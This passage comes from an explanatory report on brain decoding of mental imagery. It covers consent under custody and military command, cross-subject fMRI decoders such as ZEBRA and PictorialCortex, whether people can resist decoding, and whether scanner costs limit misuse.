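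Custody creates similar pressure, though research rules can reduce it. US rules for federally funded research on prisoners require assurance that parole boards will ignore whether someone took part. They also forbid benefits large enough to distort a prisoner's judgement. Police could not copy this approach when scanning a suspect, because the scan would be meant to affect the case.

Some suspects might want a scan, for example to support an alibi. They might choose freely, but they would probably be mistaken about what the scan could prove, because no current decoder can show whether an imagined scene is a memory. Consent based on that mistake is not valid.

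Soldiers must obey orders, so a commander's request is hard to tell apart from a command. US Defense Department rules on research therefore bar superiors from influencing whether their subordinates take part. The rules don't cover routine fitness checks or operations, where pressure to accept a decoder would be hardest to resist. In all three settings the scan would mostly benefit someone other than the person scanned, which is a good reason not to treat a signature alone as valid consent.

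### The MIRAGE authors' proposal

In the MIRAGE paper, Kneeland and colleagues briefly propose that brain decoding in clinical settings should count as a medical procedure that yields private health information. Laws on patient consent, weighing risks against benefits, and privacy would then apply. In all other settings, they think the law should require informed consent and, "where necessary, parental guidance".

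The clinical half is sensible because it relies on hospitals' existing procedures for proxy consent and doctors' existing duties of confidentiality. This half also covers both the scan and the decoded picture.

But the proposal makes protection depend on where the decoding happens. The same picture would be health information in a clinic but not in a laboratory or at a wellness company. It's unclear where a psychiatric assessment for a parole board would fall. If the health label applied in every setting, the Natural Scenes Dataset's terms might prohibit decoders like MIRAGE, because users promise not to retrieve health information about participants.

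Outside the clinic, the proposal relies on informed consent but doesn't specify what the person must know, whether consent to a scan includes consent to later decoding, or what happens to a trained model when someone withdraws. An employer might satisfy it just by collecting signed forms. "Parental guidance" is vaguer than parental permission and leaves open what should happen when a child refuses. These gaps are understandable in two sentences of a technical paper, but a law would have to fill them.

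### Broad, study-by-study and renewable consent

Consent to future uses of a scan can take three main forms:

| Form of consent | What the person agrees to | Main advantage | Main problem for imagery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Future research of a general kind, once | Many teams can reuse the data | The person cannot foresee what decoders will extract |
| Study-by-study | One project at a time | The person knows the purpose | Large shared datasets become impractical |
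| Renewable | Choices they can change over time | Consent can keep up with the technology | Cost, and data that has already spread |

*The BRAIN Initiative data-sharing ecosystem* reports that the US National Institutes of Health encourages researchers in its large neuroscience programme to seek the broadest possible consent for sharing de-identified data. Such sharing is useful, since most of the decoders tested on imagery exist because one laboratory shared its scans with others. Some participants also prefer to agree once and not hear about it again.

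The argument for renewable consent, often called dynamic consent, is that data is now shared and reused for new purposes too often for a single agreement to cover. *Designing and Evaluating Granular Consent for Data Sharing in Cardiac Disease Prevention* (2026) makes this argument about health data, especially when AI systems reuse it beyond the original consent. *Neural personal information and its legal protection* finds the same weakness in Chinese law. People in China may withdraw consent at any time, but they often know too little about what a company does with their neural data to use that right.

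*Consent in flux*, a paper about brain implants, argues that a patient's first consent should count as provisional until they have lived with the device. This also applies to imagery decoding, though less strongly, because volunteers understand much better what they are sharing once they have seen reconstructions of their own mental images. Researchers could therefore ask for consent to scanning at the start, and for consent to public release after volunteers have seen the results.

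Dynamic consent faces serious objections. In *Transparency and ongoing communication with participants in brain organoid research*, a working group on brain organoids, which are small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells, concluded that the evidence of benefit was too weak to recommend dynamic consent widely for cell donors. Members worried about the cost and about donors withdrawing at unpredictable times, and predicted that scientists would avoid cells that came with such conditions. With brain scans, researchers must also keep participants' contact details to ask them again, which makes the data less anonymous. The BRAIN Initiative study found that choices a person makes in one archive may not bind another.

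A more radical criticism is that no form of consent is adequate for neural data, because others can infer more from it than a person can meaningfully agree to. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026) reports this argument and a proposal to instead give data holders duties of loyalty and confidentiality like those of doctors and lawyers. The criticism is a good reason for limits that apply whatever a person has signed, but consent is still needed, because even a loyal data holder should ask before reconstructing what someone imagined.

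For imagery, a mixture of broad and specific consent seems best. Volunteers could give broad consent to research on how they see pictures, and choose separately whether to allow research on imagined content and resting scans. Researchers would ask again before applying a decoder that could reveal a new kind of content. Asking again would be expensive for an archive with thousands of participants. But the scans that reveal most about imagery come from a handful of people who spend many hours with the research team, and asking them would cost little.

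## Can imagery be decoded from someone who has not cooperated?

Consent rules protect people only if others follow them, so it matters whether a decoder would work on someone who refused. Nobody appears to have reconstructed an imagined picture from someone trying to prevent it, or with a decoder trained only on other people. The closest evidence comes from research on decoding language and on decoding pictures that people are looking at.

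### The 2023 language decoder

The best-known tests of cooperation used a decoder that Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin published in 2023. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which helped fund the work, summarised it in *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023). Three people each listened to 16 hours of spoken stories in an fMRI scanner, and the team trained a separate decoder for each of them.

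*Semantic decoding of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (Tang, LeBel and colleagues, 2022) describes a decoder that works by guessing and checking, because fMRI is too slow to follow individual words. A language model proposes word sequences, a second model predicts the brain activity each would produce, and the decoder keeps the sequences whose predicted activity best matches the scan. It usually recovered the gist rather than the exact words. When a participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", it produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". Participants also imagined telling one of five short stories, and the researchers could identify the story from the decoder's output.

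The team then tested whether the decoder needed the person's cooperation. They first tried decoders trained on other people's scans, which did substantially worse than one trained on the person's own. NIH reported that a decoder trained on one person could not decode another.

Participants were also asked to resist the decoder. While a story played, they silently named and imagined animals or told themselves a different story, and the decoder could no longer reproduce the story they were hearing. Another of the team's experiments suggests why. When participants heard several speakers at once, the decoder reconstructed the words of the one they were attending to, so its output depended on attention as well as sound.

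Many experts found this reassuring. Rainer Goebel, a neuroscientist at Maastricht University, called secretly reading someone's mind with this decoder "virtually impossible" in comments to the Science Media Centre, a British service for journalists. He said brains differ at a scale of a few millimetres, so a decoder needs many hours of scans from the person it will be used on. He added that even a trained decoder would fail if that person did a different mental task.

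Later work has weakened the first reason. The second still holds, although the evidence for it is thin. Three volunteers, told to resist for the length of an experiment, prevented the decoding of a story they were hearing, not of something they were imagining.

### An hour of silent films

Tang and Huth went on to reduce the training a new person needs. They published the work as a journal article in 2025, and gave the main figures in a conference paper, Tang and Huth (2024), in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*. They again scanned three people, and decoded each one with the help of the other two:

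1. The new person listens to stories or watches silent films that the other two, the reference participants, have also heard or seen.
2. A linear model learns to predict the activity of each voxel in a reference participant's brain from the activity in the new person's brain.
3. When the new person hears a new story, this model converts their scan into the activity a reference participant would probably have shown.
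4. The reference participant's decoder, trained on ten hours of stories, turns the converted activity into words.

A decoder trained on ten hours of a person's own scans scored 15.3 standard deviations above chance. A decoder trained on other people and then converted using 70 minutes of scans from a new person scored more than half as high, at 9.2 if the new person had listened to stories and 8.3 if they had watched silent films. With the same amount of data from the new person, conversion also worked better than training a decoder on that person alone.

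The silent films matter for consent because someone who had agreed only to watch cartoons in a scanner would have supplied enough data for a decoder to recover stories they listened to later. Tang and Huth warn that mixing media can hide the connection between the data people give and what others can decode from them. Their own purpose was medical, since people with aphasia, a disorder that impairs the use of language, may be unable to follow the hours of stories that the original method needs.

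The new method still requires some cooperation. The researchers say that it works only with people who willingly take part in training, and that the results become unusable if participants later resist by thinking about other things (Airhart, 2025, *Improved Brain Decoder Holds Promise for Communication in People With Aphasia*, a university news article).

### From 40 hours to none

Researchers have reduced the training data much further for pictures that people are looking at. *MindEye2* (2024) showed that one hour of a person's scans could be enough, instead of the usual 40. The team trained a shared model on several volunteers' scans, using a separate linear step for each person to convert their voxels into a common format. They then adjusted the model with an hour of scans from someone new.

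Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *ZEBRA*, removed the last hour. They trained a decoder on seven of the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset and tested it on the eighth, without any adjustment. They did this for each of the four volunteers who had completed every session. ZEBRA works roughly as follows:

1. Software converts each person's scan into a map of standard size and layout, so one network can process anyone's brain.
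2. The network turns the map into a list of features, E.
3. Another part of the network extracts Eᵢ, the features that should be common to everyone. Subtracting these leaves Eₛ = E − Eᵢ, which should contain whatever is peculiar to the person.
4. Training sets two networks against each other. One learns to identify the person from Eᵢ, and the other learns to produce an Eᵢ from which identification fails. A separate network learns to identify the person from Eₛ, which pushes individual traits into that part.
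5. A similar contest separates meaning. Training makes Eᵢ match the CLIP features of the picture the person saw, and removes information about those features from Eₛ.
6. Extra tasks, such as rebuilding the original scan from E, keep the network from discarding useful information along the way.
7. For a new person, the decoder uses only the common features. It converts them into picture features and passes these to an image generator.

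Removing signs of identity from data usually protects privacy. In ZEBRA it has the opposite effect, because it lets the decoder work on strangers.

Wang and colleagues compare ZEBRA with MindEye2 on seen pictures, averaging the results over the same four people:

| Decoder | Training scans from the person tested | Pixel correlation | Structural similarity | Two-way accuracy, AlexNet features | Two-way accuracy, CLIP features |
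|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindEye2 | 40 hours | 0.322 | 0.431 | 98.6% | 93.0% |
| MindEye2 | 1 hour | 0.195 | 0.419 | 90.6% | 79.2% |
| ZEBRA | None | 0.131 | 0.375 | 81.2% | 71.5% |

Pixel correlation and structural similarity compare the pictures directly, and higher is better for both. AlexNet is an image-recognition network, and the scores here use features from its fifth layer.

On CLIP features, which mostly reflect what a picture shows, ZEBRA keeps half of the fully trained decoder's margin above chance:

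(71.5 − 50) / (93.0 − 50) = 0.50

MindEye2 keeps 0.68 with one hour of data. A decoder not trained on a person's scans can work far better than guessing, but much worse than one trained on that person.

The paper's introduction makes the results look better because its figures come from a single volunteer. For that person, ZEBRA reached a pixel correlation of 0.153, a structural similarity of 0.384 and 81.8% on AlexNet features. Wang and colleagues describe the structural similarity as close to the 0.375 of NeuroPictor, a decoder fully trained on the person tested. But MindEye2's structural similarity is almost the same with one hour of data as with 40, so this measure is a poor indicator of how well a decoder has learned a particular brain. On CLIP features, NeuroPictor scores 93.3%, far above ZEBRA.

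Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on this in *The Pictorial Cortex* by using data from many more people. They combined four public datasets covering 219 people who had looked at photographs or watched films. Their decoder, PictorialCortex, separates each scan into parts representing the picture, the person, the dataset and the leftover variation between trials.

To decode a stranger's scan, PictorialCortex uses a neutral placeholder for the person-specific part and extracts a first estimate of the picture. It then simulates how the same picture might have appeared in the scans of each training volunteer from the matching dataset, extracts the picture part from each simulation, and averages the results. An image generator turns the average into a picture.

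Its two-way scores on CLIP features varied widely between datasets:

| Dataset | People tested | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Scenes Dataset | 1 | 77.5% |
| Human Connectome Project films | 10 | 77.0% |
| BOLD5000 | 1 | 68.3% |
| Natural Object Dataset | 1 | 61.8% |

The Natural Scenes Dataset score comes from the same volunteer as the figures in ZEBRA's introduction, and ZEBRA scored 72.3% on that volunteer. PictorialCortex is probably an improvement, but three of the four scores come from one person each. The film result comes from ten people, so it is better evidence that the method works on strangers.

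Training on more people helped both decoders. ZEBRA's CLIP score for that volunteer rose from 63.7% with four training volunteers to 72.3% with seven. Huo and colleagues found the steepest gains between 10 and 25 people, and the gains leveled off between 150 and about 200. Adding more volunteers of the same kind may therefore not be enough to match a decoder trained on the person being decoded.

Huo and colleagues also trained part of their system on resting scans from more than 40,000 people in UK Biobank, a large database for health research. Those people were not looking at pictures when they were scanned, but their scans helped build a decoder that reconstructs what other people see.

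### What the zero-data scores leave out

"Zero data" means that the person tested supplied no training data, but they still supplied the scans that the researchers decoded. The volunteers in these datasets agreed to take part, lay still and looked at the pictures, and those in the Natural Scenes Dataset did so over many sessions. Wang and colleagues averaged three viewings of each photograph, and Huo and colleagues rescaled each person's readings using the rest of the scanning session. Neither team tested a decoder on one brief scan of a reluctant stranger.

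Reconstructing seen pictures poses little threat to privacy in itself, because the experimenter chose the picture and already knows what it shows, and a person could stop the decoder by shutting their eyes. It matters for mental privacy mainly because the same methods might later work on imagined pictures, which only the person imagining them knows.

No one seems to have published a test of a cross-subject decoder on imagined pictures. Zhang and colleagues say the cross-subject results come from perception and from people who had consented, and they treat decoding without consent as a future danger. They also found that researchers had evaluated large general-purpose brain models on other tasks but not on imagery.

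If someone ran the test today, the results would probably be poor. A decoder for strangers would lose accuracy because it had not been trained on the person's brain scans, and would lose more because imagery signals are weak. MIRAGE had a CLIP score of 57.5% on imagined shapes and scenes after training on the person's own scans. If it lost half its margin above chance without those scans, as in the comparison between ZEBRA and MindEye2, it would score about 54%. This is a rough guess, because the two losses may not combine so simply.

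ZEBRA's design might make it do even worse on imagery. It uses the same kind of image generator as MindEye2, whose long feature lists seem to work badly for imagery. Wang and colleagues also say ZEBRA's main weakness is getting the subject of a picture wrong, especially when it is a rare object. Yet the subject is the part of an imagined picture that current decoders recover best.

PictorialCortex predicts 32,768 numbers for each picture, far fewer than MindEye2 but many more than the 768 in MIRAGE's image summary. A cross-subject decoder that predicts short lists like MIRAGE's would probably be a better candidate for imagery, and the Natural Scenes Dataset and its imagery session already contain the scans needed to test one. A score well above chance would be an important warning that strangers' mental images might be decodable, but a low score would not prove they are safe, since the decoder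 might just be poor.

### Training data

People can cooperate with decoding in three ways: supplying training data, lying still in the scanner, and imagining what the researchers ask for. Technical progress has mainly reduced the need for training data. Zhang and colleagues point out that when a method needs less data from a person, that person has less to agree to.

ZEBRA and PictorialCortex use other people's training data instead of the person's own. Other teams are trying to use data that the person gave for a different purpose. Converting one person's brain activity into another's normally requires both to have seen the same pictures. *Inter-individual and inter-site neural code conversion without shared stimuli* describes a method that doesn't require this and also works between scanning sites. A person's scans from an unrelated experiment might therefore be enough to adapt a decoder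 to that person.

*Meta-learning In-Context Enables Training-Free Cross Subject Brain Decoding* (2026) presents Brain-CoDec, a decoder that works on new people and different scanners without being retrained. "Training-free" can be misleading, because the decoder still takes examples of the new person's brain responses to known pictures as input.

Resting scans could be an even easier source of training data. *Rest2Visual* (2025) describes a model that predicts, from a scan of someone at rest, how that person's brain would respond to a given picture. If it worked on people it wasn't trained on, researchers could produce artificial training data for someone who had only been scanned at rest. So far it works poorly on new people. One score for the match between predicted and recorded activity was 0.38 for new pictures but 0.14 for a new person, which the paper attributes partly to having only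 eight people in the dataset.

Nobody has yet shown that any of these methods would help to decode imagery. But the trend is clear enough that refusing to provide training data should not be considered a lasting protection. People whose scans are already in public archives may no longer have that protection.

### Lying still

Decoding still depends on the person not moving. Voxels are so small that even a minor head movement shifts each one to a different piece of brain. Software can correct for slight shifts, but not for someone who keeps turning their head. Holding the head in place by force would be difficult, and the person could still clench their jaw or swallow. Sedation would stop the movement, but it would also disrupt the deliberate imagining that current decoders need.

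The need to lie still protects people from being scanned by force, but not people who are already lying still for another reason. Hospital patients try not to move during a scan because movement spoils the pictures their doctors need. Most medical MRI scans record anatomy rather than brain activity, so someone would have to add a functional scan, but the patient would have little way of telling the two apart. Whether people could be scanned less obviously in the future depends on the equipment, since every decoder described here still needs a usable recording.

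### Imagining on request

For now, an unwilling person's best protection is that nobody can make them imagine a particular thing. Suppose police ask a suspect to picture the place where stolen money is hidden, and the suspect pictures a beach instead. Even an excellent decoder would produce an image of a beach, and the police could not tell whether it was the hiding place or a diversion.

The 2023 language experiment somewhat supports this strategy. The tasks that defeated the decoder gave participants something else to think about, such as animals or another story. Concentrating on a beach is probably much easier than trying not to think of the hiding place. It may also be easier to resist decoding of an imagined picture than of a story playing through headphones, because the person resisting chooses what to imagine.

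Picturing something else does not fully protect a person. A question can bring a picture to mind before the person has chosen a substitute, and an interrogator could ask questions for hours. Nobody knows how long people can keep this up when they are tired or frightened. A decoder might also pick up traces of the hidden picture alongside the substitute.

The New York Times (2025) reported that researchers using brain implants to study inner speech could sometimes detect words that participants were not deliberately imagining. In one test, participants had to work out the number of certain shapes on a screen, a task that can lead people to count silently. The study shows that decoding can reach thoughts people were not asked to produce, and that an ordinary task can prompt such thoughts. The result does not carry over directly to scans of imagery, because implants give much clearer signals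 than fMRI and a number is far simpler than a picture.

Researchers could test resistance to imagery decoding fairly easily. Volunteers would memorise a set of pictures and receive a cue for one of them on each trial. On some trials they would picture it, and on others they would try to hide it by picturing something else of their choice. Resistance would have worked if the decoder identified the hidden picture no more often than chance. The experiment should include volunteers with little practice, long sessions and a reward for hiding the picture, because researchers would learn little about interrogations from a few minutes of resistance by trained volunteers.

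A person may also fail to cooperate, without resisting, because they do not know that someone is decoding their brain activity. A patient waiting for a scan to end, for example, has no reason to hide their thoughts by picturing a beach. The limits of current technology protect this patient, because imagery decoders rely on repeated, cued attempts to imagine the same picture, which passing thoughts do not supply. Better recordings and decoders could remove this protection even if the patient did nothing differently.

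## Does the cost of MRI scanners prevent misuse?

For now, decoding another person's mental images requires recording their brain with an fMRI scanner. A new scanner costs millions of dollars, so almost nobody could buy one to spy on a spouse or an employee. But many hospitals and universities already own scanners, and some rent them out by the hour, so the purchase price is a poor guide to who could use one.

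### What a scan requires

An fMRI scanner is a magnet weighing several tons in a shielded room, and the person has to lie inside it. Gallant Lab warns that even blinking or coughing can greatly reduce the quality of a recording. The magnet can pull in metal objects with great force, so the staff need training. Baylor College of Medicine's *Pricing Sheet Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) lists a $1,000 fee to train one person to use its scanners independently.

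Decoding also takes a powerful computer. Kneeland and colleagues trained MIRAGE's regressions on hardware with 512 gigabytes of memory and generated the pictures on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor with 40 gigabytes of memory. They see this as an obstacle to medical use, but it is a much smaller one than the scanner, because cloud companies rent out such machines by the hour. *Real-time Reconstruction of Human Visual Perception from fMRI* used an open-source cloud platform, and its code, models and data are public.

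MIRAGE's scans came from a 7-tesla scanner, which relatively few places have. The real-time team used a 3-tesla scanner, a type found at tens of thousands of hospitals and universities. They started with a version of MindEye2 trained on seven volunteers scanned at 7 tesla, and adjusted it with one hour of 3-tesla scans from one new person, who was also an author of the paper. In a later session, they tested whether the decoder could pick the picture he had seen from 50 candidates, where guessing would be right 2% of the time. Using a single viewing of each picture, it was right 76% of the time, compared with 78% for a volunteer scanned at 7 tesla. Those figures come from a slow analysis after the session. The fastest version, which took about 15 seconds, was right 36% of the time. Because the comparison is between two different people, it does not isolate the effect of the scanner, but it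 suggests that a common scanner is good enough for decoding seen pictures.

Guohua Shen's team reconstructed imagined shapes in 2019 from a dataset that Zhang and colleagues list as 3-tesla, so decoding imagined pictures does not strictly require a 7-tesla scanner. It is unclear how much accuracy MIRAGE would lose on a common scanner, because Kneeland and colleagues tested it only on 7-tesla scans.

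### Buying or renting a scanner

Auburn University's 7-tesla scanner cost $9 million (McAdory, *World's first field-installed, clinically approved parallel transmit 7T MRI scanner*, 2024). Scanners with a 3-tesla field are cheaper. Royal Holloway, University of London, agreed to pay £2,164,495 for one, including a year's warranty (notice on the UK government website Contracts Finder, 2025). The US National Institute of Mental Health committed about $5.3 million to replace and upgrade another (National Institutes of Health, award notice, *Replacement and Upgrade of 3T MRI Scanner for FMRIF/NIMH*, 2025). A buyer without a suitable building would also have to pay for a shielded room.

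Renting time on an MRI scanner is far cheaper than buying one. CMRR's *Resource Rates* lists the fees at the University of Minnesota centre that scanned the Natural Scenes Dataset volunteers. Beckman Institute's *Equipment rates* (2023) lists fees at the University of Illinois, and Martinos Center's *Core Services Fee Schedule* lists fees at a brain-imaging centre in Massachusetts. Baylor's rates are for companies.

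| Centre | Scanner | Hourly fee for its own researchers | Hourly fee for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMRR | 3 tesla | $425 | $725 |
| CMRR | 7 tesla | $650 | $1,075 |
| Beckman Institute | 3 tesla, with a technologist | $630 | $830 |
| Beckman Institute | 7 tesla | $700 | $923 |
| Martinos Center | MRI for living people | $695 | $1,001 |
| Baylor College of Medicine | MRI | Not listed | $1,100 |

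Baylor's hourly fee falls to $1,000 for customers who use 21 to 40 hours, and to $800 for those who use more than 80.

These fees make it possible to estimate what decoding one person would cost. CMRR charges $100 an hour for a technologist. If someone needs h hours of training scans and one more hour of scans to decode, then

cost = (h + 1) × (hourly fee + $100)

At CMRR's rates for outsiders, this gives:

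| Training scans from the person | 3 tesla | 7 tesla |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | $33,825 | $48,175 |
| 1 hour | $1,650 | $2,350 |
| None | $825 | $1,175 |

Only the 40-hour row matches the conditions behind MIRAGE's main scores. Decoders that need one hour of training scans, or none, have worked on seen pictures, but Kneeland and colleagues found that MindEye2's method of saving training time carried over poorly to imagined ones. MIRAGE may not need 40 hours. With three hours of training scans from one volunteer, it did better on imagined pictures than the other decoders in their comparison, though more data continued to help. Three hours of training scans and one hour of decoding would cost $4,700 at 7 tesla.

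Once someone's decoder has been built, decoding each additional mental image is cheap. MIRAGE's 16 attempts per item, including the short rests between them, take just over a minute of scanning, which costs about $21 at the 7-tesla rate.

A cost of $48,000 might deter a private individual, but it would not deter a company in a large lawsuit. The people who run the scanners are probably a stronger barrier than the fee. CMRR requires outside customers to sign a contract first, and a university that scanned an unwilling person would risk its funding and reputation.

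### Gallant Lab's answer on secret decoding

Gallant Lab says decoding cannot be done remotely or without a person's knowledge, because it needs fairly detailed recordings and every successful experiment has used equipment placed close to the head. The machines are too large to go unnoticed, and the person has to keep still. The lab thinks serious privacy effects are possible in "the 20- to 50-year time frame". It strongly opposes any decoding that is involuntary, covert or without full informed consent.

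The lab's argument is convincing about secret recording but weaker about secret decoding, because a hospital patient, for example, can know about a scan without knowing what software will later do with it.

The lab's forecast of 20 to 50 years is harder to assess. The lab considers the technology primitive because the models are immature and a person must spend many hours in a scanner. For pictures that people see rather than imagine, researchers cut those hours from 40 to one in 2024 and to none in 2025. In Discover's *We Want to Hear Your Thoughts*, Alexander Huth, who worked on the Texas language decoders, says of decoding with very little training data that "we haven't hit the limits yet". Nita Farahany says in the same article that generative AI has made brain decoding advance much faster than people expected.

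Jack Gallant's lab reconstructed film clips from brain scans in 2011. In an interview about the work, PBS NewsHour's *New Technology Creates Movies From Brain Scans*, he said he expected serious ethical problems once researchers had better models of the brain and better, more portable ways to measure it. Fifteen years later, the models are much better, but the best measurements still come from MRI scanners that weigh several tons.

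Decoding the mental images of people walking down the street would need new equipment, so it seems plausible that this is decades away. Misuse in a hospital or prison that already has a scanner seems likely to be possible sooner, because better software might be enough.

### Other ways to record the brain

Portable equipment could remove the protection that scanners provide by being large and expensive. Five alternatives to conventional fMRI do not require surgery:

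| Method | What it records | Portability | Closest result to decoding mental images |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Electrical activity at the scalp | Wearable | Category of a remembered film clip, somewhat above chance |
| MEG | Magnetic fields from currents in neurons | Large fixed machine | Reconstruction of seen pictures |
| Optical imaging | Blood oxygen, using light | Potentially wearable | Recordings of people imagining animals and tools |
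| Ultrasound | Blood flow, using sound | Potentially portable | Direction of intended movements in monkeys |
| Portable MRI | Brain anatomy | Fits in a vehicle | None known |

EEG measures voltages through electrodes on the scalp. It tracks brain activity millisecond by millisecond but locates it poorly, because the skull and other tissue blur the signals. Software can already reconstruct seen pictures from EEG recordings. *RPA* (2026), a paper on identifying seen pictures from EEG and MEG, cites several such systems, including one called NEED that works on people outside its training data without being retrained.

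EEG equipment can also be fairly simple. Balloni, Frontoni and colleagues (2026), in *EEG2Vision*, reconstructed seen pictures from recordings with 128, 64, 32 and 24 channels, and suggest that this could lead to uses outside the laboratory. To improve the results, an AI model describes the first reconstruction, and an image generator uses that description to refine the picture. This makes the pictures look better but adds no information from the brain, so a particular concern here is that details may come from the generator's prior rather than the person's brain activity.

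EEG has done much worse with imagined pictures. Zhang and colleagues found only one attempt to generate pictures from EEG of people imagining them. The only test of those pictures was to have a classifier sort them into 40 categories, and its accuracy was slightly above the 2.5% expected from guessing. The volunteers had also seen the target picture just before imagining it. Another EEG study could not decode imagery at any point in the trial.

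*Replaying the Movie in Your Mind* (Fang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) appeared after Zhang and colleagues closed their search. The researchers showed 20 people 250 two-second film clips and asked them to replay each one mentally for three seconds soon after watching it. The best decoder identified which of four broad categories a replayed clip belonged to 36.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With 20 narrower categories it scored 10.7%, compared with 5%. It correctly judged whether a clip contained a face about 65% of the time, but always giving the more common answer would have been right for 60% of the clips.

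Even these scores are probably too high. Fang and colleagues checked each neural network's accuracy on held-out trials during training, then reported its best score on those same trials, with no separate test. Some of the signal may also have been left over from watching the clip. The study did not try to reconstruct pictures, so fMRI is still the only method whose reconstructions of imagined pictures researchers have scored against a true image.

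EEG may have failed so far partly because suitable experiments are lacking. Recovering the layout of an imagined picture from scalp electrodes may never work well, because the signals are too blurred. But Zhang and colleagues think recovering its general subject is limited mainly by weak signals on single attempts and by missing data. Public EEG datasets of imagery record only the category of each item, so there is no picture to compare with the reconstruction. Zhang and colleagues propose a dataset in which volunteers memorise pictures beforehand and recall them in response to symbols, as volunteers did in NSD-Imagery.

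An experiment testing whether EEG can reveal even the subject of a person's daydream would be a useful early warning. If it can, the price of MRI scanners would no longer protect people from mass monitoring, because an employer could put EEG headsets on thousands of workers, as Chinese factories have already done to monitor concentration.

MEG measures the magnetic fields that neurons' electrical currents produce. Like EEG, it tracks the timing of brain activity very precisely. According to *RPA*, Benchetrit and colleagues used MEG to retrieve and reconstruct seen pictures in 2024. MEG patterns emerge later, last longer and are less precise when people imagine pictures than when they see them. Zhang and colleagues found no public MEG dataset of visual imagery and no reconstructions of imagined pictures.

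Using MEG instead of MRI would do little to make misuse cheaper. The US National Science Foundation award record *MEG system with integrated helium recovery equipment for cognitive neuroscience* lists $2.6 million for one new system. The Martinos Center charges the same hourly fee for MEG as for MRI.

**Optical imaging** shines light through the skull to measure changes in blood oxygen. Gallant Lab notes that it picks up the same signals as fMRI but in less spatial detail, and expects future portable decoders to use optical imaging, EEG or ultrasound. Zhang and colleagues list one imagery dataset that combines optical imaging with EEG. Twelve people briefly saw a picture of an animal or tool and then imagined their own example of it. The dataset records only whether each item was an animal or a tool, so it cannot be used to check whether a reconstruction resembles what someone imagined.

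Ultrasound can track blood flow in the brain in fine detail, but the skull weakens it, so the clearest recordings have come from animals and from people with an opening or surgical window in the skull. Researchers have used it to decode the direction in which monkeys were about to move their eyes or hands, which is far from reconstructing a mental picture.

Zhang and colleagues included studies using fMRI, EEG, MEG or electrodes inside the brain, and found that only fMRI has produced scored reconstructions of imagery. Given the studies they included, this is strong evidence about EEG and MEG, but weaker evidence about optical imaging and ultrasound. EEG, MEG, optical imaging and ultrasound are portable or potentially portable, but they all need equipment on or very near the head, so none would allow decoding from across a room.

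### Portable MRI

Portable MRI scanners use much weaker magnets than conventional ones, which makes them lighter, safer and cheaper. Cardiff University agreed to buy three for £345,000 before tax, according to Find Tender's *Purchase of 3 portable human MRI open software systems* (2025). That is £115,000 each, about 5% of what Royal Holloway paid for its 3-tesla scanner.

Nobody appears to have decoded mental images with a portable MRI scanner. Existing portable scanners mainly show the brain's structure, and the blood-oxygen signal that fMRI relies on is much weaker in their low magnetic fields. For now, portable MRI matters mainly as an example of how cheaper brain scanning affects oversight.

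The high cost of conventional MRI scanners has unintentionally helped regulate their use. *The Need for IRB Leadership to Address the New Ethical Challenges*, an article about research ethics boards, explains that institutions rich enough to own a scanner usually also have staff and procedures to oversee its use. Cost, oversight requirements and the permits that hospitals may need have together limited access. Someone who faces none of these constraints could obtain a portable scanner. Evans (2024) asks in *Ethical Oversight and Social Licensing of Portable MRI Research* whether some portable MRI research could fall outside US privacy and research-ethics rules altogether.

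Shen, Wolf and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical, legal, and policy challenges in field-based neuroimaging research*, set out guidance for this situation. They wrote it with a national working group that included neuroscientists, lawyers, ethicists and engineers. Petrie-Flom Center's *New Portable MRI Revolutionizing Brain Research Demands Ethical and Legal Innovation* (2024) calls it the first consensus guidance on the subject and reports that the group met over four years. It contains 15 recommendations. Martinos Center's *National Working Group Releases Landmark Ethical Guidance* summarises the main findings:

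- Researchers should plan studies in partnership with the communities where they will take place.
- People who use the scanners in the field urgently need new guidelines and training, including strong standards for privacy and data security.
- Researchers should carefully evaluate any AI that generates or interprets the images, and explain it to participants when asking for consent.
- Citizen scientists, who may work outside any institution, need safeguards like those that ethics boards provide.
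- Researchers still have to work out how to tell participants about unexpected medical findings if they have no insurance or live far from a hospital.

The working group included Matthew Rosen, who co-founded Hyperfine, a company that makes portable scanners. His technical knowledge was presumably useful, but he also had an interest in seeing the technology spread.

The recommendation about AI would apply directly if portable scanners could ever record enough data for decoding. The recommendation about citizen scientists may be even more important, because it accounts for people who use scanners without university oversight. But guidance for researchers cannot stop an employer or police force that does not claim to be doing research.

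Finding people to scan may not be difficult. In August 2022, Madzelan, Lawrenz and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,001 people, and respondents were overwhelmingly willing to take part in portable MRI research (*Revolutionizing Brain Research Using Portable MRI in Field Settings*, 2025). This could benefit medicine, since such research could include rural and poor communities that brain studies have often missed. This willingness also means that cheap scanners could quickly produce scans of many people who have never been to a research centre.

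### Which misuses the cost blocks

Cost does prevent mass scanning. Scanning a million people for an hour each would occupy 114 scanners day and night for a year. At the rate CMRR charges outside users for a 3-tesla scanner and a technologist, it would cost $825 million. These figures assume a decoder that needs no training scans from anyone. If each person also needed 40 hours of training scans, the cost would be 41 times as high.

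Secretly scanning someone is also impractical, mainly because of the equipment's size rather than its price. Even someone who could afford an fMRI scanner could not put a person in it without that person noticing.

Cost does much less to protect a small number of chosen targets. Scanning 100 political prisoners for an hour each would cost $82,500 at the same 3-tesla rate. A government could afford that, and it could use scanners in its own hospitals, though today's decoders would probably fail on unwilling prisoners.

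A hospital would pay even less because its patients are already in the scanner. Adding a five-minute functional scan to an appointment would use about $60 of scanner time at CMRR's 3-tesla rate for outside users. The hospital's professional duties and the law protect patients far more than the price does.

The cost of scanners also does not prevent the reuse of existing scans, which requires a computer but no scanner. Research centres have already scanned the brains of thousands of volunteers, and running a new decoder on those recordings would cost very little. The privacy of those volunteers therefore depends mainly on who can obtain the files.

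## Who could obtain brain scans, and how could decoded images be misused?

Hospitals, universities and public archives hold a vast number of brain scans, but few could be used to see what a person had imagined, because a decoder for mental imagery needs a record of brain activity over time, made while the person was imagining something.

### Which stored scans could feed a decoder

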